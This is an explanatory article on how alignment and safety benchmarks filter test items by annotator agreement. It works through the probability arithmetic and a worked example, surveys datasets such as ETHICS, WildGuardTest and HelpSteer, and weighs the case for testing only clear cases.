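# How Filtering for Annotator Agreement Shapes Alignment Benchmarks

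## How annotators' votes become test items

An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure whether an AI system behaves safely or shares human values. A typical item pairs a request someone might type to a chatbot with the answer that counts as correct, such as "harmful" or "harmless." The system's score is the share of items it answers correctly. Researchers use these benchmarks to test chatbots and guard models, which are classifiers that label requests or responses as safe or unsafe.

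A research team recruits or pays annotators to judge each item, then turns their judgments into a single correct answer, called the gold label. Annotators easily agree on some requests, such as a question about today's weather, but are divided on others. The team often deletes the items that divide them, so the finished test consists mostly of cases on which people agreed. It is unclear what a high score on such a test implies about the other cases. Some researchers think a test should contain only clear cases. Others want to keep the disagreement and score systems against it, or to settle the hard cases with written rules.

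An item is clear if nearly everyone in the relevant population would judge it the same way, and contested if a substantial share would judge it differently from the rest. The relevant population is the people whose judgment the team wants to capture, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product. The team sees votes from only a handful of annotators, and most problems arise because those votes may not reflect how the population would judge the item.

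### One request, five votes

To build the benchmark of harm judgments in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each request in eleven versions, from benign to plainly harmful. They gave the model sample requests about locks, which range from a question about how pin tumbler locks work to a request for a way to pick a house lock fast, quietly and without leaving a trace. Halfway between is a request for "ways to open basic locks if you don't have lock-picks", maybe with everyday items, which could as easily come from someone who has lost the key to the garden shed as from a burglar.

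Whether the halfway question reaches a test depends first on how the team collects its items. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets over-sample extremes such as graphic violence and innocuous requests. A team can also tell its writers to avoid divisive topics, which makes sense if the aim is to test values that nearly everyone holds. The ETHICS benchmark, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), combines this instruction with vote thresholds. Selection at this stage is hard to detect afterwards because a team can't count the questions that were never written, as it could with deleted items.

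Suppose the lock question does get in, and five annotators read it along with the team's instructions. Three choose "harmful" and two choose "harmless". In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) trace such splits to three sources. The first is differences between people, since someone who had a break-in last year may read the question differently from a hobbyist. The second is ambiguity in the item, which here doesn't specify whose lock it is. The third is variation within one person, who may answer differently on another day or make a mistake. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) add task design, since vague instructions or a finer rating scale can also increase disagreement.

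Splits of this kind are common in safety data. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, had two or more annotators label each of 225 requests, and 27.5% of the requests received a different safe-or-harmful label on re-annotation. Annotators agreed most at the two ends of the study's four-point harm scale.

### What a team can do with a 3–2 split

Under majority vote, the most common answer becomes the gold label. The lock question is therefore labeled "harmful", just like the request for a quiet break-in. Unless the team publishes the individual votes, people who use the test can't see that annotators were more divided on the lock question. A chatbot that treats that question as harmless loses the point, although two annotators in five also judged it harmless.

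Majority voting is the usual method for combining annotators' labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced text datasets up to 2022, found it in 34% of the papers that needed to combine labels. In another 46%, the method was unclear. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers of 2018 to 2025. Half of the rating tasks on social subjects such as hate speech and bias used a majority vote to settle disagreement. A quarter kept the label distribution, meaning the shares of annotators who gave each answer.

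One more elaborate way to reach a single label is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly, using statistical methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Xu and Jurgens point out that these methods assume one hidden true label per item, so they can only treat a dissenting vote as unreliability. Another way is adjudication, in which an expert or a further annotator decides split votes, or the annotators discuss them until they agree. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, combines several of these steps. Its twelve annotators were unanimous on 67% of the labels for how two statements relate, a majority settled nearly all the rest, and a designated adjudicator broke the ties. The team released every original vote with the final labels, so anyone can still find the items on which annotators disagreed.

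All these methods keep the item, but a consensus filter drops an item, or some of its votes, when annotators do not agree enough. The strictest version, a unanimity filter, keeps an item only if every annotator gave the same answer. A threshold filter requires less agreement, for instance four votes out of five. The lock question, with its 3–2 split, fails both. Majority vote would have kept the question and hidden the disagreement about it, while the filter removes the question too, so a system's answer to it no longer affects the score.

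*HateCheck* (2020), a test for systems that detect hate speech, kept a case only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label. Of the 3,901 cases its team wrote, only 22 fell short. The team removed these and every other case built from the same sentence templates, 173 in total, because removing only the 22 would have left hate against some groups less well represented than hate against others.

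Filters with two annotators are cruder and can remove more questions. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), two experts labelled how much responsibility or blame people bear in short scenarios, and the team removed every question on which the experts differed, 1,161 out of 8,800. When the team compared the sample before and after, its broad composition had changed little, but the frequencies of the judgment labels had changed. The paper acknowledges that such checks cannot recover the disagreements that were removed. A filter can remove the hard cases within each subject without changing the test's mix of subjects.

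A team can also keep an item but delete some of its votes. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of chatbot responses to train reward models. These models learn from human preferences to score responses, and developers use them to train chatbots. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators joined, and the team kept the three ratings closest to one another. Applied to yes-or-no votes, that rule would make every item unanimous, because any five such votes include three alike, and the lock question would stay in the data as a 3–0 vote.

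Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the samples because some ratings remained far apart even on a five-point scale. Across all stages, they and their contractor excluded roughly half of all annotations. They chose a fairly loose cut-off because they recognised that ratings can differ through taste as well as misunderstanding. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* is more cautious about such filtering. It advises teams to find out why annotators disagreed before they filter, warns that filtering can reduce diversity, and recommends better guidelines as the first remedy. It counted 29 papers that filtered by agreement, about 9% of those with human annotation, but these covered text datasets of every kind, few of them about safety or values.

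### Measuring agreement

Teams usually report how well their annotators agreed. The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same answer, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each mark 90% of requests "harmless" at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that annotators reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

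κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The pair who never read the requests score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. A pair who agree on 90% of such a lopsided set score only about 0.44. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people record whether papers reported their annotators' country of origin, the readers agreed 88.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was slightly below zero because hardly any papers reported the country.

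A high kappa is evidence that the annotation process was consistent, which is weaker than evidence that the data is good, and a low kappa may only mean that the subject divides people. Kappa also depends on which items are in the set, so deleting the split ones raises it. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), which presents a dataset of positions for and against various targets, excluded irreconcilably ambiguous items, and one stated benefit was to keep difficult cases from "artificially lowering" agreement. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness first rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of that rise was probably real improvement, since the team had clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable annotators as well as dropping outlying votes. Kappa then rose to 0.791 after the team deleted the samples with widely spread ratings.

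### The arithmetic of a filter

How much a filter changes a test depends on how often contested items get through it, and a little probability gives a first answer. Let q be the share of the relevant population that would call an item "harmful". An annotator drawn at random says "harmful" with probability q and "harmless" with probability 1 − q. If n annotators vote independently, all of them say "harmful" with probability qⁿ and all of them say "harmless" with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that the item passes a unanimity filter is therefore

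qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

A rule of at least four out of five admits some further outcomes. Four annotators may say "harmful" and one "harmless", which can happen in five ways, because any of the five may be the dissenter, and each way has probability q⁴(1 − q). The mirror image, four "harmless" and one "harmful", adds 5q(1 − q)⁴. The chance of passing is then

q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 5q(1 − q)⁴ + (1 − q)⁵

| Share who would say "harmful" (q) | All 5 agree | At least 4 of 5 agree |
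|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 98% |

The values are symmetrical, so an item with q = 0.3 passes as often as one with q = 0.7. HateCheck applied a slightly stricter rule, in which the four votes had to match the intended label, and 99.4% of its cases passed. If all its cases had the same q, that q would be about 0.975. Nearly all the cases were clear before anyone voted, so the filter removed few of them.

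The number of annotators matters as much as the rule. With two annotators, an item that splits the population evenly gets a unanimous vote half the time. With ten, an item at q = 0.6 passes a unanimity filter less than 1% of the time, but an item at q = 0.95 passes only 60% of the time, so the team also loses many clear items. A claim of unanimous agreement is hard to interpret without the number of annotators.

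In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for AI judges that apply grading criteria to the outputs of several systems. A criterion stays only if the judges agree on every system's output, so its chance of staying falls with each added system. With ten systems and three judges who each err 10% of the time, about 4% of criteria would remain. The term for dissent in the lock example is the term for error in theirs. The pass rate alone therefore cannot distinguish an item on which a tenth of people sincerely dissent from one on which everybody agrees but each annotator errs one time in ten.

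The filter removes many contested items and makes the remaining ones look clear. Among items with q = 0.6 that pass the 4-of-5 rule, about a fifth have a unanimous vote, and the average recorded agreement is 84%, compared with 60% in the population. About a fifth of the passing items also have the minority's answer as their gold label, because four or five of their annotators happened to come from the 40%.

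### A worked example

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate items, 600 of them clear (q = 0.95) and 400 contested (q = 0.6), and five annotators vote on each. A model matches the gold label on 98% of clear items and 60% of contested ones, and these two rates never change. If the team keeps every item and takes the majority vote, the model scores 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 60% = 82.8%.

Now the team applies the 4-of-5 rule. About 98% of the clear items (586) and about 42% of the contested items (170) pass. The contested share drops from 40% of the candidates to about 22% of the test.

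| Rule | Clear items | Contested items | Contested share | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, majority vote | 600 | 400 | 40% | 82.8% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 586 | 170 | 22% | 89.5% |
| All 5 agree | 464 | 35 | 7% | 95.3% |

The same model scores almost seven points higher under the first filter and more than twelve points higher under the second. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the model errs on about one request in twenty, although it errs on more than one in six in the original mix.

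The contested items could not be identified from the recorded votes. Among the items that pass the 4-of-5 rule with one dissenter, about 134 are contested and 122 are clear, so an item with a 4–1 vote is slightly more likely to be contested than clear. The filter would still improve the agreement statistics. If half the items of each kind lean towards "harmful" and the other half lean equally strongly towards "harmless", kappa is about 0.50 for the full set and 0.73 after the 4-of-5 filter, even though the annotators and their votes are the same.

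These numbers are illustrative and rest on simplifying assumptions. The formula treats annotators as independent random draws from the relevant population. Real annotators often come from one platform or country and work from the same instructions, so they may agree with one another more than the public would. In that case, contested items pass more often than the formula predicts, and their labels lean the same way each time. The formula also assumes that each person has a settled opinion, but Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time. This inconsistency makes clear items look more divided than they are. A filter removes some of those items along with the contested ones, and removing misjudged items is a good reason to filter.

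The example's result depends most on the accuracy assumed for the model. A model that was right 98% of the time on both kinds of item would score 98% with any filter or none. The example also holds accuracy on contested items at 60%, although filtering improves their gold labels somewhat. When the team keeps everything, a five-person majority vote picks the population's minority answer for about 32% of the items with q = 0.6. Among the items that pass the 4-of-5 rule, the figure is 21%. A model that always sided with the population's majority would therefore go from 68% to 79% on contested items, and part of the rise in its overall score would come from better labels.

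## Where alignment and safety benchmarks filter for agreement

ETHICS applied the 4-of-5 rule from the worked example to three of its five tasks. Other benchmarks used looser or stricter rules, and some filtered at a stage that people reading the scores are unlikely to think about. The datasets below are examples of these practices and don't show how common each one is.

### ETHICS and its contested posts

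*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, to measure whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments. In the justice and deontology tasks, models predict whether a claim is reasonable, such as an excuse for not walking someone's dog. In the commonsense task, they predict whether a narrator clearly did something wrong. In the virtue task, they identify which character trait a scenario shows, and in the utilitarianism task, they predict which of two situations is more pleasant.

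The ETHICS team wanted to avoid moral dilemmas. The benchmark labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have had to do it, because the team assumed that each scenario mentions everything relevant. For the short commonsense scenarios, the team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, other crowdworkers relabelled them, and the team discarded those with low agreement.

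The required level of agreement varied by task. For justice, deontology and commonsense morality, at least four of five workers had to agree. For virtue ethics, three workers judged whether each trait fitted the scenario, and the trait stayed only if all three gave the same answer. For utilitarianism, workers ranked a set of situations, seven others compared each neighbouring pair, and the set stayed if a majority agreed with the original ranking on every pair. An item that splits the population 60–40 passes the virtue rule 28% of the time and the four-of-five rule 42% of the time. A single pair of situations passes the majority-of-seven rule 71% of the time if the 60% side with the worker who ranked it. Other things being equal, the utilitarianism score therefore covers more contested items than the virtue score, and the paper averages the two.

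The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement on the verdict. They counted upvotes on comments that gave a verdict, so most voters were endorsing a judgment they had just read. If the voters had judged independently, this rule would have excluded practically every contested post. Since most did not, 95% agreement on the forum may correspond to rather less agreement among people who are asked separately.

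The team also collected about 1,000 posts on which readers were split, with agreement between 40% and 60%. These posts have no gold label. The team used them to test whether a model's uncertainty about its own verdict could at least distinguish contested posts from clear ones. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen contested post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

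Three language models of the time scored 56% (ALBERT-xxlarge), 58% (BERT-large) and 69% (RoBERTa-large). BERT-large had labelled 88.5% of the ordinary commonsense test correctly, so a model could do well on clear cases without being able to recognise unclear ones. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because posts with agreement between 60% and 95% are in neither set. However, the models had learned the task from examples that passed the same filters, and all three are very small by today's standards.

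ETHICS has a second test set of the examples that two small models found hardest. The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test set and 47.9% on the hard one. The paper attributes the drop to the selection of hard examples. Part of it may also come from the labels, because examples that models get wrong will include some with doubtful labels, and the paper describes an extra round of consensus cleaning only for the ordinary test set.

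The original annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. To estimate the influence of culture, the team had ten workers from India label each short item in the commonsense test. Their majority vote matched the gold label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. This figure probably overstates agreement between the two groups, because the items had already passed a filter for agreement in the first group and a majority vote of ten hides most individual dissent. If each Indian worker had independently matched the label only 74% of the time, the majority would still have matched it about 94% of the time.

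ETHICS is still in use in 2026, at least as source material. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know which social norms bind everyone and which belong to one culture. It takes 290 of its 975 "universal" norms from ETHICS, whose annotators came from three English-speaking countries. However, three annotators with broad cross-cultural backgrounds reviewed each universal norm, and people with first-hand knowledge of the culture reviewed the culture-specific ones. A norm was kept if at least two of three annotators confirmed its proposed label. This removed 23.5% of the candidates, leaving 3,323 of 4,345.

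With only two possible labels, this rule removes norms whose proposed label lost the vote and keeps those whose label won 2–1. Annotators were unanimous on 93% of the universal norms and nearly all the culture-specific ones. When two people labelled a balanced sample of 100 norms from scratch, however, their kappa was 0.78, which implies about 89% agreement. People may agree more readily when they confirm a label than when they choose one.

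### Other test sets

WildGuardTest, a test for guard models, has a much milder filter. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) started from 1,725 pairs of a request and a chatbot's response. Three annotators answered yes, no or "unsure" to whether the request was harmful, whether the response was a refusal and whether the response was harmful. The majority answer became the gold label. The team removed items on which all three annotators gave different answers, but kept those with a 2–1 split over harm. Kappa was 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses, so many gold labels probably rest on 2–1 votes.

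Two other steps favoured agreement. Annotators had to match the researchers' answers at least 80% of the time on a screening task, which makes it harder for people with a different sense of harm to qualify. After the annotators voted, the team had GPT-4 label the items and inspected those where its labels differed from the annotators'. This check missed items that GPT-4 and the annotators both got wrong, and the paper also scores GPT-4 on WildGuardTest. NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* lists WildGuardMix, the dataset that contains WildGuardTest, as a ready-made safety evaluation.

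A team can also get clear items by writing them to be clear from the start. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how an industry and academic consortium did this. Experts wrote 725 short fragments such as "make a bomb" and combined them with templates into 43,090 prompts. Two other experts checked each fragment for relevance, but the paper doesn't describe a vote on which ones to keep. The team left out prompts whose danger depends on context, such as "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator. The team would probably also have left out the question about opening locks without lock-picks.

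To check the guard model that does the benchmark's scoring, three annotators later judged 1,320 chatbot responses to these prompts. They found the work relatively straightforward because the test items were so clear-cut, and they were unanimous on 85.4% of the responses. The team settled the rest, about one in seven, by majority vote. Clear prompts can evidently still produce responses that are hard to judge. Vidgen and colleagues present v0.5 as a proof of concept that nobody should use to assess real systems, so later versions may differ.

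Filtering for agreement is awkward for cultural benchmarks because differences between people are their subject. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two native speakers per country answer yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether it sounds natural and whether it is harmful, and removed the item if either speaker answered "no" to any question. The speakers also rated how culturally sensitive or specific to their country each item was. Their agreement on these ratings was only moderate (weighted kappa of about 0.5), and the benchmark averaged their rankings instead of requiring them to agree. It could therefore include items whose sensitivity the speakers disagreed about, but none that only one of them considered harmful.

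A benchmark's stated agreement rule can also suggest more disagreement than its raters had. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025), five raters at US universities answered a set of either-or questions, and the gold label required a majority. A 3–2 vote would have been enough, but the raters were unanimous on 68% of the items and split 4–1 on the other 32%. The team had preferred questions that do not depend strongly on culture, and these make up 83% of the set.

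### Training data for reward models

Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2 heavily because early experiments had suggested that agreement is crucial for training. Noisy ratings can make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score. On average, 3.41 annotators rated each sample. If every sample had either three or five, roughly a fifth had ratings that differed enough to require two more annotators. The team and its contractor also removed the ratings of annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which excludes careless workers but may also exclude people with sincere but unusual tastes.

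The final cut removed samples with widely spread helpfulness ratings, regardless of how annotators had rated the four other attributes. Agreement rose mainly on helpfulness and on correctness, which tracks it closely. Kappa for correctness rose from 0.715 to 0.793, almost as much as kappa for helpfulness, while kappa for verbosity rose only from 0.536 to 0.548 and kappa for complexity from 0.416 to 0.427.

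*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. For each sample, three to five people compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. As with HelpSteer2, the researchers kept the three votes closest to one another. They dropped the sample if even those differed by more than 2, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

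By itself, this rule keeps samples on which annotators slightly prefer opposite responses, because −1 and 1 are only two points apart. But the team then averaged the three votes, rounded the result to a whole number and excluded samples that came out at 0 from reward-model training. This removed every remaining sample with mixed preferences, since three votes that favour different responses and lie within two points of one another must be a mix of −1s and 1s, which averages −1/3 or 1/3 and rounds to 0. Three votes for the same response never round to 0, so the team trained the reward models only on samples where the three remaining votes were unanimous, although up to two dissenting votes may already have been removed.

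### Filters on agreement among AI models

Some teams replace the human voters with AI models, which makes very large datasets affordable. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven AI judges to label about 563,000 chatbot responses as harmful or safe. The team kept responses that either no judge or at least five judges labeled harmful, and discarded the rest. This removed 45.4% of the training data and raised kappa from about 0.23 to 0.805. The paper takes the rise as a sign of effective filtering, although any filter on agreement raises kappa.

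The rule is also lopsided. A 5–2 vote is enough to keep a response as harmful, but a response is kept as safe only if all seven judges agree. Agreement between some judges was very low. Kappa between StrongReject, which scores responses against a rubric, and a judge that uses Claude was 0.033, barely above chance. Some of the discarded responses were presumably hard cases, but others may have been ordinary ones that a single badly calibrated judge got wrong.

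*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents training data and guard models for images and text, handled disagreement in two ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o labelled the safety of each image, and images on which they conflicted were discarded. Three guard models judged requests and responses, and they often disagreed. For these, *SafeAtlas-VL* used existing labelled data to estimate how often each combination of verdicts goes with unsafe content, which allowed split votes to serve as evidence about risk.

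Agreement among models is weaker evidence that an item is clear than agreement among the same number of people. Two models from one company may share a blind spot, so an item can pass even though many people would dispute its label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) dropped items without a majority among its AI judges, and also items labelled "unsafe" that the judges did not recognise as unsafe. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but the correctly labelled items would have been useful, because a guard model needs to learn about the dangers that other models miss.

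Test sets use such filters too. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) kept an Indonesian question only if at least two of three AI models rated it acceptable and none flagged a significant problem. A comparison with human annotators suggested that the models may have misjudged about 22% of the questions they accepted.

Filtering can also occur when a team checks an automated judge against human annotators. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, two annotators reviewed 216 of the agents' runs. The team scored its AI judge only on the 210 runs where the annotators agreed, and the judge matched them on 202, or 96.2%. Excluding the six disputed runs made little difference, because counting them all as misses would still give 93.5%. On a subject where annotators disagree more often, the same practice could make a judge look reliable even though nobody had checked it on the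 disputed cases.

### Teams that keep the split items

Several recent teams kept items that a consensus filter would have deleted. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks, had three annotators label each of 251 samples and reviewers settle the unresolved ones. The team dropped only eight samples and kept 11 on which all three annotators had chosen different labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a Chinese safety benchmark that gives cases more scrutiny when AI models disagree. Human experts check a 20% sample of the cases on which three models agree. If all three differ, a fourth model reviews the case, and experts check 80% of such cases. One of the three final labels is "disputed".

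A dataset can also mark which of its items are contested. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses ASSEBench, which gives each record of an agent's actions two human labels, one under a strict protocol and one under a lenient protocol. The paper counts an item as ambiguous if its two labels differ, and compares samples of 150 clear and 150 ambiguous items. PluriHarms, the source of the lock example, deliberately includes requests from the middle of the scale.

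In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of chatbot responses from 1 to 5. The team examined the 50 responses with the widest spread, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. A two-point cut-off on the full set of ratings would have removed all 50. The team sorted the reasons for the disagreement into seven recurring patterns, which required keeping the individual ratings.

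| Dataset | Use | Annotators per item | Rule | Share removed, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: justice, deontology, short commonsense | Test and training | 5 | At least 4 agree | – |
| ETHICS: virtue | Test and training | 3 | All agree | – |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | Test and training | 7 | Majority backs every comparison | – |
| ETHICS: Reddit posts | Test and training | 100 or more votes | At least 95% give one verdict | – |
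| HateCheck | Test | 5 | At least 4 match the intended label | 4%, including related cases |
| WildGuardTest | Test | 3 | At least 2 agree | – |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Test | No vote on items | Experts write clear-cut prompts | – |
| ScopeBench | Test | 3 | At least 2 confirm the label | 23.5% |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Test | 2 | Either can reject | – |
| *AURA-Eval* | Test | 3 | Reviewers settle unresolved cases | 3% |
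| HelpSteer2 | Training | 3 to 5 | Keep the closest 3, drop if spread exceeds 2 | About 10% of samples; about half of annotations across all stages |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Training | 3 to 5 | Keep the closest 3, drop if spread exceeds 2 | – |
| *Do Encoders Suffice?* | Training | 7 AI judges | 0 or at least 5 "harmful" votes | 45.4% |
| *SafeAtlas-VL*, images | Training | 2 AI models | Both agree | – |

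## The case for testing only clear cases

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) argued that benchmarks for language tasks such as marking metaphors should contain only clear cases. They thought hard cases make comparisons between systems unfair, because current theory can't settle which label is right. They still wanted researchers to study hard cases, which show where a theory has difficulties. Once the theory can handle them, a team can add them to the test.

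### A failure needs a right answer

A benchmark can count an answer as wrong only if someone knows the right one. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated how much items without a known answer can distort a comparison between two systems. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900. Some of those agreements will be chance matches on hard items, at most 125 with 95% confidence. Suppose also that two systems are equally good on the easy items and can only guess on 125 hard ones. On each hard item, there is a one-in-four chance that only the first system matches the label, and the same chance that only the second does. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √(125/2), or about 8 items. A cautious bound (Chebyshev's inequality) then allows a gap of up to 35 items, or 3.9% of the 900,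 by luck alone.

Doubtful labels can also hide real failures. When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this for fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In a sample of 300 simple maths problems from a set called SVAMP, they removed 27, and the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. Most of the errors had come from faults in the test, but the rest were real. In another set, a sentence described someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and most models wrongly took "it" to mean the pen. These were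 models from January 2025, and newer ones probably no longer make such mistakes. The method doesn't depend on which models are tested, though, because any error on a cleaned test is the model's fault.

Contested items can also make a model look better than it is. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that annotators give their own judgments, while a trained model can learn to predict the most common label. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most English speakers in the US would probably say no, but many pedants and regulators have said yes. With enough questions like this, a model could outscore every individual annotator without understanding language any better than they do.

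The best reply is that a contested item can have a known answer that isn't a single label. If 60% of people would call the question about opening locks harmful, a model can be right or wrong about that percentage. Bowman and Dahl describe discarding such items as the simplest approach, but they also suggest asking models to predict the label distribution, or accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support. The drawback is that each item needs many more votes. In *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy write a rubric for each ambiguous dilemma, so graders can assess a model's reasoning without requiring one verdict.

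Filtering doesn't guarantee that the remaining labels are right either. The 125 items in the example that may have been coin flips had passed a unanimity filter with two annotators, and kappa was a respectable 0.8. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of the agreed items were easy, the two annotators could have disagreed on at most 33 of the 1,000 items. Five annotators who are unanimous on 660 items would meet the same standard, although their kappa would probably be only about 0.64. A team that wants clear cases should therefore hire more annotators rather than aim for a high kappa.

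### Careless votes

Some disagreement between annotators has nothing to do with values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as causes, and calls the resulting disagreement noise. Filtering for agreement is an easy way to remove this noise, because the team already has the votes and doesn't need to ask annotators why they disagreed. The filter also removes some good items, but this matters little if the team has plenty of candidates.

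But the same filter also removes disagreement that isn't noise. Kraus and Kroll want to minimise disagreement in tasks like counting words, but keep it in tasks where annotators draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. In one of their examples, a classifier separates factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect annotators to agree on "Easter is a Christian holiday" but to disagree about a comment on some men's misery that ends with "Bless them!", partly because of where the annotators live and who they are. Judging whether a request is harmful is more like classifying that comment than counting words.

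There is also evidence that dissent follows patterns. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a 2008 experiment by Reidsma and op den Akker, in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels matched that annotator's other labels much better than a second annotator's. Random slips couldn't produce this result, but a consistent bad habit, such as overusing one label, could.

### Whether cleaner training data helps

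Advocates of filtering can also point to training experiments. In *Noise or additional information?*, Jamison and Gurevych (2015) trained simple classifiers on five language tasks, such as detecting political bias in blog posts and rating how sad a headline is. They removed the training items with the lowest agreement but left the test sets unfiltered. This significantly improved results in four of the five tasks, with the largest gains on test items that divided the annotators. For political bias, the correlation with the annotators' average rating rose from 0.144 to 0.210 on those items but fell slightly over the whole test, from 0.236 to 0.231. In the same four tasks, a stricter cut-off did worse than no filter, probably because it left too little training data.

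These results count against the idea that filtering training data must hurt performance on contested items. However, the gold label of a divided item was usually the majority's answer or the average rating. A better score means the classifier predicted the typical annotator better, and it could have ignored the minority. Some samples were also tiny, with only 20 headlines in the divided group.

*A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in medicine. Seven pathologists classified 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous, and the majority vote became the gold label. The team trained an image classifier on different selections of the training images and always tested it on the same unfiltered set.

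| Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 84.5% |
| All except those with a 4–3 vote | 85.1% |
| Unanimous or 6–1 | 84.6% |
| 6–1 only | 83.1% |
| Unanimous only | 79.9% |

Dropping the images with the most disagreement did no harm, and the small gain is within the variation between training runs. Training on the unanimous images alone lowered the score by almost five points. Much of that loss may come from having fewer images, because the team didn't equalise the sizes of the selections, and training on 800 randomly chosen images gave only 79.3%. Wei's team was also working on a question that presumably has a true answer, since a growth either is precancerous or isn't, whereas the question of how to handle a contested request may not have one.

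For chatbots, the broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). It covers 13 ways of cleaning preference data, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. Some methods use a language model or reward models to judge which response is better, while others use simple criteria such as the prompt's complexity. They then remove the suspicious pairs or, in some versions, swap their labels. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, on the cleaned data, and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to 200 prompts, and a separate reward model scored their answers.

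The most consistent method used a committee of six reward models. It removed a pair if more than half of the models gave the higher score to the response labeled as worse in the dataset.

| Dataset | Average reward, original data | Average reward, committee method | Wins or ties for committee method | Methods (of 13) that raised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 70.5% | 8 |
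| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 65.0% | 3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 77.0% | 6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 75.0% | 5 |

The win-or-tie rate makes the cleaned data look better than it is, because two equally good models would both score above 50% if they ever tied. Cleaning can clearly raise the average reward too, but it often doesn't. The reward rose in just 22 of 52 cases across all methods and datasets, and only the committee method raised it on all four datasets. When Yeh and Li repeated the committee method with four other base models, it raised the reward in 11 of 16 cases. On HelpSteer2, whose creators had already filtered heavily for agreement, eight of the 13 methods lowered the reward.

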